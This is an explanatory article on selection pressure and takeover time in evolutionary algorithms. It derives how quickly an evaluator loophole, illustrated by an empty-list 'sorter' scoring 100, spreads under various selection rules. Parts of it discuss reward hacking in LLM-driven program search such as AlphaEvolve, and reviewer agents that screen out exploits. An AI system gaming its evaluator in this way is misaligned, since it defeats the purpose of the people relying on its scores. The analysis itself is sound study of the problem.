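# Selection Pressure, Takeover Time and the Spread of a Loophole Through an Evolving Population

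## Evolutionary search, its score and the loopholes in it

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, scoring them, and building new candidates from the better-scoring ones. Engineers use these algorithms to produce timetables, crew schedules and control software, and to repair faulty programs. They suit problems where nobody can calculate a good answer directly but a computer can check how good a proposed answer is.

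Eiben and Smith's *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) traces evolutionary search to 1948, when Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search", and to 1962, when Hans Bremermann ran computer experiments with it. Separate schools grew up in the 1960s, among them Holland's genetic algorithms in the United States and Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies in Germany. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, followed in the early 1990s. The schools encode and alter their candidates in different ways. Eiben and Smith point out that their selection rules differ only by tradition, because a selection rule uses only scores and so works the same on a string of bits as on a program.

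### The loop

A run starts with a population, usually a random sample of possible solutions, though users sometimes add a few good ones they already know. Identical copies count separately, so one type of candidate can make up a larger or smaller share of the population. The population evolves through changes in its mix of candidates, while each candidate stays the same. The population size almost always stays constant, so each extra copy of one candidate takes the place of another.

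Next, a program or procedure called the evaluator runs each candidate and returns a number, its score. For a simulated walking robot, the score might be the distance the robot covers before it falls. Eiben and Schoenauer write in *Evolutionary Computing* that this step takes 99% of the computation in most real-world problems. They add that the score is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem.

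Selection then picks parents, usually at random with better odds for higher scores, and the same candidate can become a parent many times in one round. Weak candidates normally keep a small chance too, because a search that breeds only from the current leaders easily gets stuck. For a long time the most popular rule made a candidate's odds proportional to its score. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that under this rule a single outstanding candidate can take over the population in a very short time, however carefully the user scales the scores. Most users have since moved to tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats. Truncation selection is simpler. It keeps the top fraction of the population and copies those candidates equally. Both rules depend only on the order of the scores, so the size of a lead has no effect.

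Mutation randomly alters a copy, while recombination merges parts of two parents into a child. Most mutations have to be small, since large ones turn the search into a random walk, so a child usually keeps most of what earned its parent a high score. Selection reduces the population's diversity and variation increases it, and a working algorithm needs some balance between the two.

Finally, the evaluator scores the children, and a replacement rule determines which parents and children go on to the next round. The loop repeats until the computing budget runs out, a candidate is good enough, or the best score has stopped rising for some time.

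### Replacement and elitism

Generational replacement replaces all the parents at once with a complete set of children, while steady-state replacement adds one child at a time and removes one existing member. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a simple steady-state scheme: pick two members, compare their scores, and overwrite the worse one with the pair's offspring. Parents and children then coexist, so there are no distinct generations. For comparison, 1,000 single replacements in a population of 1,000 can be treated as one generation, because they produce the same number of children. The timing still differs slightly, because a new candidate in a steady-state algorithm can become a parent at the next step, whereas in a generational one it has to wait until the whole new generation is complete.

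Elitism means always keeping the best candidate, or the best few, unchanged. Plain generational replacement doesn't guarantee this. The best candidate may by chance never become a parent, or mutation may damage all its children, and then the best score in the population falls. Eiben and Schoenauer note that schemes where parents compete with their children for places are automatically elitist, and that users can add elitism to other schemes by keeping the best parent whenever the best score would otherwise drop. The Auckland scheme is also elitist, since the top-scoring member never loses a comparison.

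This is an easy way to avoid losing a good solution. But it protects whichever candidate has the highest score, which matters a great deal when that candidate does not do the job.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Since 2023 several groups have used large language models for the mutation step. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose candidates are programs. Each pass through its loop samples a parent program and some other programs from a database, puts them and their scores into a prompt, gets a proposed code edit from the model, applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, runs the same loop. Its example settings keep 500 programs on five "islands" (groups that evolve apart and exchange a few members at intervals)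 and put three top-scoring programs and two deliberately different ones into each prompt. Unlike random mutations, the model's edits are syntactically aware and draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the user, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve runs many passes concurrently, so its generations are not clearly separated, and its rule for sampling from the database largely takes the place of parent selection and replacement in a classical algorithm. A feature can also spread without being inherited from the parent, because the model can copy ideas from any other program in the prompt.

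### Proxy score, intended goal and loophole

Researchers mostly call the evaluator a "fitness function". The evaluator returns a proxy score, which selection acts on. The intended goal is what the designers wanted that score to stand for. A loophole is a flaw in the evaluator that lets a candidate score high without serving the intended goal. An exploit is a candidate that uses a loophole, or the inherited feature that does so, such as a particular line of code. An honest solution is a candidate whose score comes from doing the intended task, even if it does the task badly. For example, a sorting program that puts half its numbers in the wrong place is honest if its low score reflects that.

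Practitioners have long known about the gap between score and goal. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose algorithms had produced something unexpected. They suspect that the most common source of such surprises is the difference between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In some cases the score measured the wrong thing. In others the measure was sensible but the software that computed it had a bug, such as one that let a physics simulator create energy from nothing. Both kinds of flaw are loopholes in the sense above. Not every surprise was an exploit, though, since the collection also has a category for solutions that were better than the researchers had thought possible.

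The intended goal separates the two, but it is often vague. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The participants rarely had a complete specification at the start, and they worked out what they wanted partly by looking at candidates that scored well but were useless. The sample is small and limited to one system, and the evidence comes mostly from interviews and chat logs. Still, the study suggests that some loopholes exist because nobody had yet thought about the case in question, rather than because a designer made a mistake translating a clear goal into code.

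Evolutionary search is also surprisingly good at finding loopholes. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a flaw in the measure is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome. That simplicity matters a lot because most mutations are small. A correct sorting routine needs a loop, comparisons and swaps that all work together, while making a program return nothing may take one changed line.

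### Why selection treats an exploit like any other good candidate

The selection step chooses parents using only the candidates' scores. If two candidates both score 90, one by sorting well and the other by a trick, they have equal expected numbers of offspring. If the trick scores 95, it gets the same advantage as a real improvement to 95 would. Eiben and Smith write that the evaluation function "defines what 'improvement' means", and the algorithm has no other measure of improvement. Any result about how quickly the highest-scoring candidate spreads under a given selection rule therefore also applies to an exploit, as long as the exploit has the highest score.

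The two can still fare differently outside the selection step. Mutation may break a delicate honest program more often than a one-line trick, or the other way round. An honest lineage (a candidate and all its descendants) may keep improving, while an exploit that already has the maximum score cannot score any higher.

AlphaEvolve's users write a problem statement in ordinary language, which goes into the language model's prompt. This gives the model some description of the intended goal at the mutation step, so it might decline to propose an obvious cheat. Once a cheat has a score, however, the problem statement plays no part in ranking it.

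Protecting the evaluator's code does not remove the difficulty either. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes running each program inside an isolated test harness. These measures block tampering with the scoring from outside, but a candidate can still score too highly under the rule as written. Bäuerle and colleagues still report reward hacking, another name for the use of loopholes, as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Some newer systems add a separate check. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a second AI agent reviews the candidates and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function before they reach the database. This reviewer is effectively part of the evaluator, and it may close many loopholes but have some of its own.

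### An empty list that scores 100

A small example, invented for the purpose of calculation, makes these ideas concrete. A population holds 1,000 programs, and the intended goal is a program that sorts lists of numbers. The evaluator gives each program a shuffled list, looks at every pair of neighbouring numbers in the output, and returns the percentage of pairs in the right order, from 0 to 100. If the output is

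2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 9, 11

there are ten neighbouring pairs, three of them (2 and 1, 5 and 4, 10 and 9) in the wrong order, and the score is 70. A program that hands back its shuffled input untouched scores about 50, because in a random order each pair has an even chance of being right.

The honest programs in the population reach a score of 70 because they sort the list only partly. Then a mutation produces one program that returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so the percentage of pairs in order is strictly zero divided by zero, and the evaluator's author had to decide, knowingly or not, what score to give it. This evaluator looks for pairs out of order, finds none, and returns 100.

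The loophole has a real precedent, though the population of 1,000 and the scores of 70 and 100 are made up. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) reported that his group's repair tool GenProg was given tests that checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, and it "fixed" the program by making it always output the empty set. Weimer advises people who write such tests to ask first whether the empty program can pass them. The invented evaluator fails that check.

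A program that sorted perfectly would also score 100, but the population does not contain one yet, so only the empty-list program has the top score, and its share is one in a thousand. If all the other programs score exactly 70, the average is 70.03, a rise too small to notice. The best score, which AlphaEvolve's users mostly watch, jumps from 70 to 100 at once and stays there, so it doesn't show how far the exploit has spread. The average does show this, because it equals 70 plus 30 times the exploit's share as long as the programs without the exploit still score 70. It reaches 85 when descendants of the empty-list program fill half the population and 100 when they fill all of it.

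The population's mean score may take a number of generations to rise from 70.03 to 100, perhaps a handful and perhaps hundreds, and the lineage may die out before it spreads. How fast do the descendants of that one program displace the other 999, and what determines their speed?

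## Selection pressure and how it is measured

After one round of selection, the expected number of copies of the empty-list program may be 1.4, 3 or 10, depending only on the rule that picks the parents. Selection pressure is the degree to which a rule favours better-scoring candidates in reproduction or survival. It has no single unit. Researchers have measured it by the growth in copies of the best candidate, the rise in the average score, and the number of candidates that leave no offspring. Two rules that agree on one of these measures can differ a lot on another. This matters for an exploit, which starts as a single unusual member of a large population.

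### The selection rules

Each selection rule fills as many places as the population has members. A candidate's expected number of copies is the average number of places it wins. This number averages exactly 1 across the population, so a candidate's share is expected to grow if its number is above 1 and shrink if it is below.

Under proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's mean score. For the empty-list program, this is 100/70.03, or about 1.43.

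Boltzmann selection, or softmax selection, does the same after replacing each score f with exp(f/T), where T is a "temperature" that the user sets. Every extra point of lead therefore multiplies a candidate's odds by the same factor. At a temperature of 30 the empty-list program expects 2.7 copies, and at a temperature of 10 it expects 19.7. A very high temperature makes the choice almost random, while a very low one gives nearly every place to the leader. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, thought it made some sense to start with weak pressure and raise it gradually. They took the idea from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as its temperature falls.

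The remaining rules use only the order of the scores. Linear ranking sorts the population and assigns expected numbers of copies that fall in a straight line, from β for the best candidate to 2 − β for the worst. β lies between 1 and 2, since a value above 2 would give the worst candidate a negative expected number of copies. The best candidate's expected number of copies is therefore never more than two.

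Tournament selection has one setting, the number of candidates in each tournament, s. The top candidate wins every tournament it enters. In a population of N, it enters a given tournament with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^s, which is close to s/N. There are N tournaments, so it receives about s copies on average. For 1,000 programs and tournaments of three, the exact average is 2.997.

Under truncation selection, each member of the top fraction τ gets 1/τ copies. If the top 10 percent of 1,000 programs breed, the best program and the hundredth best each get ten copies.

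Goldberg and Deb derived the equations for linear ranking with β = 2 and for tournaments of two, and found that the two rules are identical in expectation. Blickle and Thiele (1995) proved that they also produce the same expected distribution of scores.

### Growth ratio

The growth ratio is the factor by which a candidate type's share of the population multiplies in one generation. If the share is P before selection and P′ after it, the growth ratio is P′/P.

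Under tournament selection the share of the top-scoring type follows from a short argument. A tournament fails to copy that type only if all s draws miss it, which happens with probability (1 − P)^s. The expected new share is therefore

P′ = 1 − (1 − P)^s

While the type is rare, this is almost exactly s times P, so the growth ratio starts at s. It then falls, because members of the type increasingly meet each other in tournaments. When the type holds half the population, the ratio for tournaments of three is 1.75. Under truncation selection, the ratio stays at 1/τ until the type fills the breeding fraction, and the type then takes every place in the next round. Under proportional selection, the empty-list program's ratio starts at 1.43 and falls to 1.18 by the time its descendants hold half the population. Goldberg and Deb checked such curves against simulations with 200 to 256 candidates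 and found close agreement.

The replacement rule can raise the growth ratio as much as parent selection does. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a steady-state algorithm by Darrell Whitley that picks a parent by linear ranking and replaces the current worst member with the child. Each step multiplies the best type's share by about 1 + β/N, so over a generation of N steps the share grows by a factor of about e^β. With β = 2 this is 7.4. Even with β = 1, where every member is equally likely to become a parent, the factor is about 2.7, which is higher than for a tournament of two, and all of that growth comes from replacing only the worst members. Whitley had reported fast results from Genitor, and Goldberg and Deb argued that its high growth ratio alone could explain them.

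### Selection intensity

Selection intensity describes the whole population. It is the rise in the mean score that one round of selection causes, in standard deviations of the score:

I = (mean score after selection − mean score before) / standard deviation before

Animal and plant breeders used selection intensity before computer scientists did. A table on the Dutch agricultural site Groen Kennisnet, *From selected proportion to selection intensity*, gives a value of 1.755 for breeding from the best 10 percent. The value is the same for a population of programs, and in both cases it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

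Cantú-Paz (2000), in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, lists the selection intensity formulas for the common rules. For tournaments, the intensity is the expected maximum of s random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.564 for two draws. Miller and Goldberg (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, were among those who derived this formula. For truncation, the intensity is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off point divided by τ, and for linear ranking it is (β − 1)/√π. For proportional selection, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. This ratio shrinks as the scores converge, so the pressure fades when the candidates become hard to tell apart.

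Intensity is a good predictor of how fast a population improves by many small steps. The standard test case is a string of l bits whose score is the number of ones. Starting from random strings, the population needs about (π/2)·√l / I generations to reach the best string, where I is the intensity. For 500 bits this is about 62 generations with tournaments of two and 23 with tournaments of ten. Cantú-Paz ran populations of 500 on this problem, 30 times for each setting, and used the formula to confirm the calculated intensities. Those calculations also cover the replacement rule. In a population of 1,000, choosing parents at random and removing the worst member at each step gives an intensity of 3.36 over a generation's worth of replacements, nearly twice that of breeding from the best 10 percent.

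### Loss of diversity

Blickle and Thiele proposed a third measure, the loss of diversity, which is the proportion of candidates that selection doesn't pick at all in one round. For tournaments they estimated it as

s^(−1/(s−1)) − s^(−s/(s−1))

which gives 0.25 for tournaments of two and 0.385 for tournaments of three.

Motoki (2002), in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, simulated tournament selection and found a much higher loss of diversity than Blickle and Thiele. They had calculated as if every candidate received exactly its expected number of copies. The draws are random, so a candidate with an expected 1.5 copies still has a 22 percent chance of getting none. Even a tournament of size one, which is a purely random choice, leaves out about 37 percent of a large population.

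Motoki therefore calculated the probability that each individual candidate loses out. Number the candidates from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Candidate k wins a given tournament with probability (k^s − (k − 1)^s)/N^s, and it must fail to win all N of them. Averaging over the candidates gives

loss of diversity = (1/N) · Σ (1 − (k^s − (k − 1)^s)/N^s)^N

In a large population, the share of individuals left without offspring in each round is 0.432 for tournaments of two and 0.504 for tournaments of three, and Motoki's simulations agree with these figures. Tournaments of three are a mild setting by most standards, yet they leave half the population without offspring.

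The correction for truncation depends on how the program makes the copies. Blickle and Thiele's figure of 1 − τ is right if each survivor gets the same number of copies. Motoki analysed the version in which the algorithm draws parents at random from the survivors, so some survivors are never chosen. Breeding from the top half then loses 57 percent of the population instead of 50 percent.

### Where the measures come apart

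The table compares the measures for a large population with normally distributed scores. Its last column assumes random draws, as Motoki's formulas do.

| Rule | Selection intensity | Expected copies of the best | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ranking, β = 1.5 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Tournament of 2 (or linear ranking, β = 2) | 0.56 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Tournament of 3 | 0.85 | 3 | 0.50 |
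| Tournament of 5 | 1.16 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Tournament of 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Truncation, top 50% | 0.80 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Truncation, top 47% | 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.59 |
| Truncation, top 20% | 1.40 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Truncation, top 10% | 1.76 | 10 | 0.90 |

Tournaments of three and truncation at 47 percent raise the mean score by the same amount, but the best candidate gets 3 copies on average under tournaments and only 2.1 under truncation. Truncation discards every candidate below its cut-off, including the median one, and gives each survivor the same expected number of copies. In tournaments of three, a candidate that outscores a fraction q of the population gets 3q² copies on average, so the median candidate gets 0.75 and the number keeps rising up to the best candidate.

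Truncation also reduces the variance of the scores more than the tournaments do. By Blickle and Thiele's formulas, reproduced in Stillwell's (2001) thesis on evolutionary algorithms, the variance falls to 35 percent of its previous value after truncation and to 56 percent after the tournaments. Stillwell concluded that truncation loses more diversity than tournaments of equal intensity. That still holds with Motoki's correction, but the gap is smaller. The old estimates of the loss were 0.385 for tournaments and 0.53 for truncation. The corrected estimates are 0.50 for tournaments and 0.59 for truncation, or 0.53 for truncation if it copies its survivors exactly equally.

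Rules that give the best candidate the same number of copies can also differ in intensity. Tournaments of ten and truncation at 10 percent both give it ten copies, but truncation raises the mean noticeably more. Cantú-Paz warned against treating rules of equal intensity as interchangeable and passed on Thomas Bäck's rule of thumb, which is to prefer the one that leaves the most variance.

### An exploit is an outlier

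The growth ratio is more useful than selection intensity for studying how a loophole spreads. Selection intensity averages over the whole population and assumes that fitness is normally distributed, but the first member to exploit a loophole has a fitness far outside that distribution.

In the invented population of 1,000 programs, the mean score is 70.03 and the standard deviation is 0.95. One round of tournaments of three raises the expected number of empty-list programs from one to three, the fastest growth the rule allows. The mean rises only to 70.09, so the selection intensity in that round is about 0.06, compared with 0.85 in the table.

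A tournament of three and truncation at 47 percent have about the same selection intensity, so intensity alone gives no reason to prefer either. An honest population that improves by many small steps would advance at a similar rate under both rules. An exploit, however, would spread faster under the tournament, where its early growth factor per generation is 1.4 times as large. If every offspring inherits the exploit, the growth formulas above give about 216 copies after five generations under the tournament and 44 under truncation.

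An exploit doesn't need the top score to start spreading. With tournaments of three, any candidate that outscores more than about 58 percent of the population gets more than one copy on average. Under truncation at 47 percent, an exploit just above the cut-off gets the same 2.1 copies as the leader. An exploit with a middling score stops spreading once enough higher-scoring candidates have multiplied.

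### Whether the size of the lead matters

Linear ranking, tournaments and truncation ignore the size of an advantage, so an exploit one point ahead spreads as fast as one thirty points ahead. If the evaluator gave the empty list 71 points instead of 100, the empty list would still beat every honest program in the example, and a tournament of three would still give it about three copies in the first round.

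A small lead is more fragile for other reasons. An honest program that improves by two points overtakes an exploit that scores 71, but not one that scores 100. A mutation that lowers the score of a copy of the exploit by five points would drop it below the honest programs if the exploit scores 71, but leave it on top if the exploit scores 100. The margin therefore affects how long the exploit stays first, but the selection rule responds only to whether it is first.

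Under proportional selection, an exploit's scoring margin determines how fast it spreads. An exploit with 71 points has an expected 1.01 copies after the first round, against 1.43 for one with 100. In Goldberg and Deb's exact solution, each type's share after t generations is proportional to its starting share times its score to the power t. An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent of the population therefore reaches 3.4 percent after ten generations if it scores 100 points, but only 0.115 percent if it scores 71.

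Proportional selection would slow the exploit in the sorting example, but the size of this effect depends on where the score scale starts. If the evaluator added 1,000 points to every score, the empty-list program's expected number of copies would drop from 1.43 to 1.03, though the programs had not changed. If the honest programs scored only 2 points each, as they might early in a run, the same exploit, still scoring 100, would have 48 expected copies in the next generation.

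Programmers have tried to repair these problems by rescaling the scores before selection, and one common repair is worse for exploits than the problem it solves. Sigma scaling, in the version that Stillwell describes, gives a candidate

1 + (its score − mean score) / (2 × standard deviation)

expected copies, so that a candidate one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.5. This keeps the pressure steady when the scores bunch together. In the sorting population, though, the scores bunch so tightly that the empty-list program stands almost 32 standard deviations above the mean, and it expects 16.8 copies. An exploit with 71 points would also expect 16.8, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the lead.

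### Rules that count as equivalent

Many researchers treat selection rules that give each rank the same expected number of copies as interchangeable. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) tests whether such rules also involve the same amount of chance.

An algorithm has to turn each candidate's expected number of copies, which is an average, into a whole number. The simplest method is a roulette wheel that gives each candidate a slice proportional to its expected copies and is spun once for every place to be filled. A candidate with one expected copy may then get none or several. Stochastic universal sampling spins the wheel only once, with as many evenly spaced pointers as there are places, so a candidate with one expected copy gets exactly one, and a candidate with 2.4 gets two or three.

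Gulayeva and colleagues gave every candidate the same score and switched off mutation and recombination, so any change in the population had to come from random sampling. They counted the generations until all candidates were identical and measured the proportion of the population selected in each round. They used populations of 100 to 400 and ran each setting 100 times.

Most of the supposedly equivalent pairs differed. Under linear ranking with β = 2, a population of 300 took an average of 448 generations to become uniform when the algorithm used the roulette wheel and 1,195 when it used universal sampling. At β = 1.2 the averages were 586 and 5,064. Tournaments and ranking also differed in most versions. Tournaments of two behaved like linear ranking with β = 2 and universal sampling only if the algorithm drew competitors without replacement, so that every candidate took part in the same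 number of tournaments. With ordinary random draws, the tournaments were noisier.

These experiments do not affect the equivalence in pressure, because a flat score exerts none. They concern how much the result of a round scatters around the average, and that scatter may matter little for many ordinary uses. Stillwell compared three ways of sampling from the expected copies of a tournament of seven: the usual tournaments, universal sampling, and a deliberately noisy method. On a 50-bit version of the counting-ones problem, they needed 10.6, 10.5 and 11.6 generations, respectively, to find the optimum. Stillwell took this to suggest that the scatter is largely irrelevant. On a harder problem, however, the noisy method took 40 generations and ordinary tournaments took 28, which suggests that the scatter can matter.

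Random variation in the number of copies made affects a lone exploit more than an established type, because the exploit has no other copies to average over. Two selection rules can both give it an expected three copies but differ in how often it gets none.

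## Takeover time

Takeover time is the number of generations that selection alone takes to fill a population with copies of its best member. Goldberg and Deb introduced it in 1991 to compare selection rules, and it is still a standard measure of selection pressure. In the sorting example, it estimates how many generations the empty-list program takes to displace the other 999 programs.

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the population's n candidates has the top score at the start. Selection copies candidates without mutation or recombination, so every copy of the best candidate is as good as the original. The calculation also tracks expected shares, as if every candidate received exactly its average number of copies, fractions included. Goldberg and Deb measured the time until the best candidate held n − 1 of the n places, because under most selection rules its expected share approaches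 100 percent without ever reaching it.

Goldberg and Deb warned that a real algorithm does not find the best possible solution within its takeover time. It usually has to assemble that solution from parts first, and each improvement starts a new takeover before the last one has finished. An exploit like the empty-list program fits the assumptions behind takeover time better, because it arrives complete and no later candidate can score more than its 100 points.

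### The tournament formula

The derivation is easier if it follows the candidates that are not the best. Call their share of the population Q. A tournament of size s copies one of them only if all s draws come from this group, which happens with probability Q^s. Their share in the next generation is therefore

Q′ = Q^s

After two generations the share is Q^(s²), and after t generations it is the starting share raised to the power s^t. The starting share is 1 − 1/n, and the clock stops when the share has fallen to 1/n:

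(1 − 1/n)^(s^t) = 1/n

Taking logarithms of both sides gives s^t = ln n / (−ln(1 − 1/n)). In a large population −ln(1 − 1/n) is almost exactly 1/n, so s^t is close to n ln n. A second logarithm gives Goldberg and Deb's result:

takeover time ≈ [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

For 1,000 candidates, the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84. Dividing by ln s gives a takeover time of 12.8 generations for tournaments of two, 6.4 for tournaments of four and 4.5 for tournaments of seven. Because takeover time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the tournament size, halving the time requires squaring the tournament size, first from two to four and then from four to 16.

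The best candidate can take over a small population quickly, even under mild selection. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) uses tournaments of three to choose parents. With 40 candidates, the best one has a 7.4 percent chance of winning each tournament, against 2.5 percent under a purely random choice. Over 40 tournaments it gets about three copies on average, and the formula gives a takeover time of 4.5 generations.

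Linear ranking can be much slower. For β below 2, Goldberg and Deb approximate the takeover time as 2 ln(n − 1)/(β − 1), which gives 27.6 generations for β = 1.5 and 1,000 candidates. The same figure applies to tournaments of two in which the better candidate wins only 75 percent of the time.

### Truncation and proportional selection

Under truncation selection the best type multiplies by 1/τ in every generation until it fills the population. It starts at 1/n, so

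takeover time = ln n / ln(1/τ)

For 1,000 candidates and a breeding fraction of 20 percent, the takeover time is 4.3 generations. De Jong, in *Evolutionary computation*, rounds the result up to a whole number, which is five here, because selection works in complete generations. The formula also covers evolution strategies, which keep the best μ of λ children, so the breeding fraction τ is μ/λ. Slides adapted from Eiben and Smith's *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing* give seven children per survivor as the traditional setting and three as a more recent one. With 1,000 children, these settings give takeover times of 3.5 and 6.3 generations.

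For proportional selection the answer depends on how the scores are distributed. Goldberg and Deb considered n candidates whose scores run evenly from 0 to 1. Each candidate's share after t generations is proportional to its score to the power t, and integrating over the scores gives the best candidate a share of

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(t + 1)

Setting this to 1 − 1/n gives t + 1 ≈ n ln n, or about 6,900 generations for 1,000 candidates. Under tournament selection the exponent must also reach about 6,900, but it is s^t, which doubles every generation for tournaments of two, whereas under proportional selection it grows by only one. Raising the scores to a power c before selection divides the takeover time by roughly c, and Goldberg and Deb suggest that this helps explain why several researchers adopted such scaling.

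| Rule | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of 2 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| Tournament of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Tournament of 7 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Linear ranking, β = 1.5 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| Truncation, top 50% | 6.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Truncation, top 20% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Proportional, evenly spread scores | 460 | 6,900 | 92,100 |

The very long takeover times in the last row occur because the best candidate has close rivals. When 1,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second-best candidate scores 99.9 percent as much as the best, so proportional selection barely distinguishes the two. The empty-list program has no close rivals, because every honest program scores 70. With only two scores in the population, the takeover time is 2 ln(n − 1) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. For scores of 100 and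 70, this is 39 generations. If the exploit scored 71, takeover would take 974 generations. If it kept its 30-point lead but the evaluator added 1,000 points to every score, takeover would take 500. Proportional selection therefore does not reliably prevent a fast takeover.

### The growth curve

The table shows the expected share of the empty-list program in a population of 1,000, starting from one copy. The last column uses the scores of 100 and 70.

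| Generation | Tournament of 2 | Truncation, top 50% | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 23% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 40% | 51% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 64% | 100% | 3.4% |
| 11 | 87% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 98% | 100% | 6.7% |

Under tournaments of two, the exploit's share of the population follows an S-shaped curve. While copies of the exploit are rare, they almost never meet in a tournament, so their number doubles each generation. At generation 5 there are about 32 copies, and the mean score has risen only from 70.03 to 70.9. The exploit takes 9.4 of its 12.8 generations to reach half the population. The middle of the curve is steep because doubling a large share adds many copies at once. The mean score is 77 in generation 8 and 89 in generation 10.

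Growth then slows because the copies increasingly face each other in tournaments, and an honest program can still reproduce when it faces another honest program. Each generation squares the honest share, so it keeps falling, from 36 percent to 13 percent to 1.7 percent.

Truncation has no such final phase. Every copy of the exploit lies above the cut-off and receives exactly two places, however many other copies there are. By generation 9 the expected 512 copies more than fill the 500 breeding places, so no honest program can become a parent and the exploit fills the whole population one generation later. The formulas show the same difference. When s equals 1/τ, both rules start with the same growth ratio, but the tournament formula has the extra term ln(ln n)/ln s, which is 2.8 generations for 1,000 candidates and tournaments of two.

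Random sampling alone makes a population uniform much more slowly than selection does. With a single best candidate among 300 and linear ranking with β = 2, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time of about 11 generations. Gulayeva and colleagues measured 448 generations with equal scores and roulette-wheel sampling.

### Takeover in steady-state schemes

In a steady-state algorithm, n single replacements count as one generation. Rudolph (2000), in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, derived exact results for several such schemes. The simplest draws two members at random and overwrites the worse with a copy of the better. This is the scheme from the Auckland lecture notes without mutation or recombination.

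Suppose that i of the n members are copies of the best candidate. Their number rises by one only if the pair contains one copy and one other member, which has probability 2(i/n)(1 − i/n). On average, the algorithm needs n²/(2i(n − i)) replacements for this to happen. In a population of 1,000 that is about 500 replacements while there is a single copy, two when the copies fill half the population, and 500 again when a single honest program remains. Adding the waits for every i from 1 to n − 1 gives

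expected takeover time = n · H(n−1)

where H(n−1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). For n = 1,000 it is 7.48, so takeover needs about 7,480 replacements, or 7.5 generations. Generational tournaments of two need 12.8.

The steady-state tournament is faster because each step both copies the winner and removes the loser, and the new copy can compete in the very next step. Over the first 1,000 replacements, the expected number of copies grows about 7.4-fold, compared with 2-fold under generational tournaments. The empty-list program therefore fills half the population after about 3.7 generations instead of 9.4. The second half takes as long as the first, because the last honest programs disappear only when a tournament pairs them with a copy of the exploit. Larger tournaments shorten the takeover. If the best of three random members overwrites the worst, takeover time falls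 by a third, to 5.0 generations.

Smith's *On Replacement Strategies in Steady State Evolutionary Algorithms* compares seven replacement rules and checks the formulas with 1,000 runs for each population size up to 1,000. The table applies some of these formulas to 1,000 candidates. A tournament of two chooses the member to copy in every row except the one with random parents, which follows from the same method.

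| Which member the algorithm deletes | Replacements | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 4,090 | 4.1 |
| The worst, with parents chosen at random | 7,480 | 7.5 |
| The loser of the parent tournament | 7,480 | 7.5 |
| The loser of a separate tournament | 7,490 | 7.5 |
| The oldest | 7,490 | 7.5 |
| A random member | 14,950 | 15.0 |

The separate-tournament, oldest and random rules can delete the last copy of the best candidate by chance, so the figures for them assume that the algorithm prevents this. Rudolph's *Takeover Times of Noisy Non-Generational Selection Rules that Undo Extinction* does so by reversing any step that removes the last copy.

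Goldberg and Deb found that Genitor's rule of always deleting the worst member creates strong selection pressure even with random parents. If deletions were random too, a type that fills 1 percent of the population would receive 1 percent of the births and 1 percent of the deaths, so its expected share wouldn't change. When the algorithm deletes only the worst member, the best type still receives 1 percent of the births but loses no members until it has filled the population. Its births accumulate, which produces the growth factor of about 2.7 per generation.

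The probability that a random parent is a copy of the best candidate is i/n, and adding up the waits again gives n · H(n−1). An algorithm that picks parents at random and deletes the worst member therefore has the same mean takeover time as Rudolph's tournament of two. If a tournament also picks the parent, the takeover time drops to 4.1 generations. Goldberg and Deb's approximation for Genitor, ln(n − 1)/β, gives a slightly lower 3.5 generations for β = 2 because it leaves out chance delays and the slight slowing near the end. By contrast, Cantú-Paz calculated that deleting a random member adds nothing to the selection intensity.

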